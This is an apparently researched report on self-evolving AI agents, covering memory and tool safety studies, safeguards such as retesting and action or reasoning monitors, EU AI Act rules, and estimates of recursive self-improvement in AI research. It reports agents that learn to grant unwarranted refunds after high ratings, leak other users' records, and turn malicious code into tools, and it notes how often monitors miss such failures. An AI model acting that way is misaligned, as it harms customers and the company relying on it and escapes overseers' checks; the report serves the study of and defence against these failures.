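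Tools from outside carry the same risk. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The most careful model refused only 7% of them. When the researchers told the models to check for safety first, that model refused 69%.

### How realistic the evidence is

None of these studies measured harm in a deployed agent. In the studies of the coding agent and the seven models, the memories came from the agents' own work, but the harmful requests came from standard tests. These results show how an agent would respond to such requests, not how often people make them.

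Ordinary requests can lead an agent to give undeserved refunds or misplace private data, so these failures may matter more to a normal company. But the evidence for them is more artificial, because researchers wrote the experiences by hand or searched for tasks that would cause trouble. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also starts from a constructed memory. Removing that memory made unsafe answers much rarer, which shows that a bad memory can cause them but not how often an agent would develop such a memory.

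Shao and colleagues came closer in a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations. The agent's behaviour on ten test questions was stable at first, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. So a lesson like the one in the refund example can arise without anyone writing it in, at least with simulated customers.

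### Testing the agent again

The most direct safeguard is to keep a fixed set of safety tests and rerun them with the agent's current memory, tools and weights. The company should run them on a copy so that the deployed agent can't learn from the tests. The test requests also need to resemble the agent's real work. Otherwise the harness may not retrieve the notes that cause the problem, and the agent will look as safe as it did with random skills in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

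Passing such tests gives limited assurance. If the agent behaves safely in all 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because an agent with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The simulated refund agent also shows that a test can go out of date within a few conversations. A company could rerun a small set of tests after every change and a larger set each month, but it would still have to decide which changes are too risky to use before the next monthly test.

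A person could review those changes before they take effect. This works well for a note such as "Always refund" or a tool that exposes private data, but less well for the skills in Zhang and colleagues' study, which contained nothing objectionable. A reviewer would have approved instructions for publishing a page, and the problem appeared only when someone asked the agent to publish something harmful.

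Limiting what the agent may learn avoids some of these judgements. The garden-tool company could allow notes about tables and units, but not about individual customers or about when the agent may skip a confirmation. Storing examples of refusals also helped in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), protecting memories that had worked well reduced the average loss of earlier abilities from 2.3% to 0.7%. But if the company judged its notes by customer ratings, it would also protect the note about refunds.

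Separate stores protect private data better, because the agent can't reveal a record it never receives. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with made-up users in which an agent sometimes retrieved another user's records from a common pool. Either separating the stores or checking who owned each record prevented this. But with separate stores, the company loses some of the benefit of shared experience. A reasonable compromise would be to share notes on the database's layout and keep everything about customers separate.

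Checks can also catch an unsafe action just before it happens. Zhang and colleagues added a program that approved or blocked each action. When one model used skills, the program reduced its rate of unsafe actions from 87% to 44% on household tasks, from 31% to 7% on tool-use tasks and from 66% to 20% on computer tasks. The agent's completion rate on harmless tasks also fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. Das and colleagues instead monitored the model's written reasoning, and caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor caught about nine in ten of the failures caused by memory or standing instructions, but only 55% of those caused by tools, since an agent may reason sensibly and then call a flawed tool.

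### Inspecting and undoing what an agent has learned

| | Text notes | Saved tools | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a bad lesson | Anyone can read the notes | A programmer can read and test the code | Only the model's behaviour reveals it |
| Undoing one lesson | Correct the note and its copies | Repair the tool and anything built on it | Train again, at some risk to other abilities |
| Undoing everything | Restore an earlier version | Restore an earlier version | Restore the old weights or delete the adapter |

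Restoring the old weights also discards the useful lessons, but further training may not fully repair the new weights. When Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models extra safety training, its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

Rollback also leaves some effects in place. Restoring last month's notes won't recover refunds the agent has paid, or correct a model the company has since trained on the agent's transcripts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and found little evidence on repairing what an agent has derived from a bad record, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. The company should therefore rerun its safety tests after a rollback, and again after the next few updates.

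Much of this work falls to the company that uses the agent. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for programmers, says they control where and how the tool's files are stored. It suggests removing sensitive information, limiting file sizes and deleting old files, but doesn't tell programmers to repeat safety tests as the memory grows. This advice covers one product, so it doesn't settle what Anthropic's safety framework requires for its own models.

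### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that only answers questions about garden-tool sales would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the company used it to rank job applicants.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. A recruitment agent could create one by favouring applicants from one school, saving those choices as successes and learning from them. Article 15 also requires protection against attempts to manipulate a system's training data or inputs, which would plausibly cover some planted records.

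Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass an assessment before sale, and the provider has to repeat it after a "substantial modification". Changes in a learning system don't count as one if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. The provider of the recruitment agent could, for example, describe what kinds of notes it will save and how its performance may change. If the provider later decided to also update the weights, the agent might need a new assessment.

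The Act therefore doesn't require a new assessment for every note. It relies partly on monitoring after sale, which its *Recital 155* describes as a way to deal faster with risks from systems that continue to learn. A recital explains a law's purpose but doesn't impose duties.

These rules were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, reports that they will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

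## Whether these methods add up to self-improvement

An agent that rewrites its own notes or code is improving itself in a literal sense. But discussions of self-improving AI are usually about a bigger possibility, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

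People now call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers write that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities contribute to its further improvement, while others require faster-than-exponential growth, or AI systems that do all the work without people. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point.

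It is easier to discuss the evidence if we separate three claims:

- An agent gets better at its job.
- An agent gets better at improving itself.
- AI systems speed up the building of their successors.

Most studies of memory, weight updates and search test only whether an agent gets better at its job. Once the garden-tool agent has noted that German prices are in cents, it will answer more of the analyst's questions, but it won't write better notes. To show that the agent had become better at improving itself, the company would have to find that it gained more from its next round of learning than it otherwise would have. It might do so if it had learned to record how it knew each fact, for example. The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of the few experiments to test this kind of improvement. Its evolved agents produced better successors than the original agent did, but the experiment compared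 only single runs.

Neither kind of improvement would show that AI systems speed up the building of their successors. Building a new model involves deciding what to investigate, running large experiments and training the model, and an agent that is good at database queries may not help with any of that. Faster research at an AI company wouldn't show that its agents improve after deployment either, because agents that forget everything after each task can speed up research if they are already good enough programmers.

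### How far improvements can compound

Suppose an improvement of size x makes possible a further improvement of ρx, which makes possible another of ρ²x, and so on. If ρ is below 1, the total is:

x + ρx + ρ²x + … = x / (1 − ρ)

With x = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the improvements are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they add up to 20%. The agent does improve itself, and each improvement helps it find the next, but in the end it gains only twice as much as it did from the first change. If ρ is 1 or more, the improvements don't die out:

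| ρ | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 20% | Stops at 20% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 65% | Stops at 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% | Keeps rising by 10 points a round |
| 1.1 | 33% | 159% | Rises by more each round |

After three rounds, a process that will stop improving and one that will improve faster and faster differ by only six percentage points (27% against 33%). Few experiments on agents are precise enough to detect a difference that small.

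To estimate ρ, the company would need to know what would have happened without the first improvement. Suppose a revised agent scores 10 points higher than the original. The company has both agents propose further changes to the same harness, with the same budget, and tests the results on new questions. If the revised agent's changes gain 8 points and the original's gain 3, the first improvement led to 5 extra points. Dividing these by the first improvement's 10 points gives a ρ of 0.5. Counting all 8 points would give 0.8, which is too high because the original agent would have gained 3 of them anyway.

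The company would also have to repeat the measurement over several rounds, because the easiest changes usually come first and ρ may fall as the search goes on. A test with little room left for improvement would make ρ appear to fall sooner.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies a similar model to AI research as a whole, including the people who do it. His version of ρ has three parts:

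R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly an increase in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 1.2, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.8, R is 0.75 and the effect of each improvement fades. If the company finds a way to check and use more of its agents' work, so that χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2, and the company could cross the threshold without a more capable model.

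In Burtsev's basic model, more computing power or more researchers speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress is not evidence that R is above 1. An advantage can grow by a factor of at most R in each development cycle, so the time needed to build a new model also limits how fast improvements compound. Companies also learn from each other. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and a further 0.4 from each other's, their combined R is 1.1, and improvements can compound across the industry even if they would fade within either company.

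Burtsev's model does not include an estimate of R. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that adding agents and computation to a problem brings more repetition and waste. He expects these losses to limit compounding, so that progress is closer to linear than exponential. His argument implies that χ falls as companies automate more of their research. Companies could test this by tracking how much of their agents' work ends up in the next model.

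### Making the results of search permanent

A search on its own leaves the agent no better at the next task. But a developer can train the model on what the search found, which turns a temporary gain into a lasting one:

1. The model makes many attempts at each of a large set of problems.
2. A verifier picks out the attempts that succeeded.
3. A training program updates the weights to make such attempts more probable.
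4. The search starts again from the stronger model, on harder problems.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go this way by playing against itself. Its search found better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone. Training then taught the network to favour those moves, so the next search began with better guesses.

Suppose a language model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of attempts. A search that makes 100 attempts at each problem and checks them with a perfect verifier solves about 63% of the problems. If training on those solutions raises the model's success rate to 10%, the search needs only ten attempts per problem to solve about as many. The developer can use the freed compute to search for solutions to problems that were previously too hard, then train on those solutions too.

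The gains compound only if the training also helps with problems the search hasn't solved. If the model has just memorised the solutions, it will be no better at harder problems in the next round. Skills learned on one set of tasks also often fail to carry over to another.

The cycle also needs a more reliable verifier than a single search does, because any mistake the verifier accepts can end up in the weights. The model could learn the most from the hardest problems, but on those even a good verifier can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Training on these answers might then weaken the model that starts the next search. The cycle therefore suits formal proofs and well-tested code much better than sales advice.

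Even a good verifier may not be enough. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task also has to be easy to repeat. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project. It's easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item online, but Amazon would block a thousand agents going through its checkout. Developers can build copies of websites for training, which Patel expects to get easier as coding agents improve, but they can't rerun a court case or the first three years of a business a thousand times.

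### Whether agents need to learn on the job

Patel concludes that agents will have to learn such work from a small amount of real experience. In June 2025, he called models' inability to keep learning a "huge huge problem" that developers wouldn't solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

People at Anthropic were more optimistic. That August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

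Agents might learn a job without any change to their weights, which is one reason for optimism. Patel describes this view in his 2026 essay before arguing against it. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful. If a model's context could hold six months of work, the model could learn the job from that. It would learn slowly only during its original training, which happens once and serves billions of sessions. Transformer reports that several companies already offer context windows of one to two million tokens.

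Patel replies that a context can't keep growing as a model learns from more and more users. He also thinks compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise, whereas a context mostly preserves details. He considers the present arrangement wasteful because, by his estimate, 30% to 50% of an AI company's computation goes to running models for users, and hardly any of what happens in those sessions improves the model. In an August 2026 essay, Pathways AI adds that experts often can't put what they know into words. An agent that learns only through written notes might miss that knowledge.

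The experiments give each side some support. Keeping past work in the context did best in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments and on *Continual Learning Bench*, but those task streams were short. In *Continual-ARC*, training helped Qwen far more with new kinds of puzzle, but Qwen learned from a stronger model's replies rather than from its own experience, as it would on the job.

Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so his prediction is hard to score. If he meant models that update their weights as they work, it hadn't come true by August, when Pathways AI said continual learning consisted entirely of text files and the harnesses that manage them. Anthropic's dreaming also works on text. If useful memory counts, there has been real progress, such as Claude's gains on the database questions.

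In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This is only indirect evidence, because the models may have failed for reasons unrelated to learning. Still, Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic so far, especially for learning through weight updates.

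Learning on the job may also matter less for AI research than for other work, because an AI company can test much of its code automatically, repeat its experiments, and train a new model on what the last one got wrong. Transformer quotes Lambert as saying that companies only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the weaker claim that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. If he is right, AI could speed up its own development even if each agent starts every project with the same weights.

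### How much AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside figures on oversight and computing power. The index rates work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, Claude does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

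Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast research moves. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

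The best outside evidence on the speed of AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let its researchers interview staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

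The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's own work on AI research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, so Anthropic hadn't yet claimed a doubling. Part of the difference comes from unreleased models, which raised one estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 when they were included.

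Outsiders can't fully check this result. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

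### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Research can go twice as fast with ρ above or below 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to find out which it is. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing, and they call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The calculation follows one improvement around the loop:

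1. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. An algorithm that is 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points.
2. More capable models increase the effective amount of research. Suppose each point on the index adds z% to research effort. The first step then adds 0.065z%.
3. More research produces better algorithms. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient.

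A 1% improvement therefore leads to a further 0.065z% improvement, so ρ is 0.065z, which reaches 1 when z is about 15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for ρ to reach 1, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated z from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which makes ρ about 0.6. At that value, feedback would eventually more than double the effect of an outside improvement, but it wouldn't keep progress accelerating by itself.

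The 9% average is probably too high, because engineers may overestimate how much Claude helps them and research also depends on experiments that Claude can't speed up. If engineers were only twice as productive, the figure would be 4% per point and ρ would be about 0.3. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold rise had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

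Bottlenecks could still stop it, since better algorithms may require larger experiments, and companies may run short of computing power or data. Two of the paper's authors say in their note for METR that they don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming. They consider the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the calculation.

Acceleration could also be confined to tasks that are easy to check. AI systems might improve rapidly at optimising code but slowly at sales or negotiation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such a system might still discover how models can learn efficiently by updating their weights during use, and so spread the improvement to other work. In their account, AI research can accelerate before models are able to learn on the job, and the faster research may then make such learning possible.

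### The share due to memory, adaptation and search

None of these estimates separates the effects of memory, weight updates or search from those of other changes. Between February and August, Anthropic could have increased the work Claude leads by using a stronger model, improving its harness, running more agents or giving them better notes, and any of these would raise the index. METR's estimate covers all causes of faster progress, and Cunningham and colleagues' model represents ability as a single number.

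Their model does count the computation a company uses to run AI researchers, including any search those researchers do. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But agents could use that computation either for search, by trying more solutions to each task, or to complete more tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much of AI research spending goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of labour. That would help show how far companies have automated research, but it wouldn't distinguish an agent with useful notes from one without them.

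*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a possible unit for such comparisons, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement as a given method provides. Suppose a memory raises an agent's score from 40% to 50%. If a model trained with three times as much computation scores 50% without the memory, the memory's compute-equivalent gain is 3.

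Davidson and colleagues surveyed tools, prompting methods, harnesses, ways of choosing among answers, and training on improved data. On the benchmarks where researchers had tested them, most of these methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because newer models already have many of these methods built into their training or harnesses.

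The unit also has limits. A method can be worth a factor of ten on one benchmark and nothing on another, and two methods that are each worth a factor of five may together be worth much less than a factor of 25. Measuring these factors requires several models that differ mainly in training computation, and outsiders have only uncertain estimates of how much recent models used.

An AI company has that information and could run the experiment. It could randomly assign research tasks to agents that keep their memory and agents that start without it, using the same model and the same total computation. It could then test how large a model without memory would have to be to do as well. If a memory improved performance across the whole Epoch Capabilities Index as much as 20% more training computation would, the gain would be about 1.2 points, slightly more than the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8.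 To learn whether the memory also helps improvements compound, the company would have to measure how much faster agents with the memory improved the next model.
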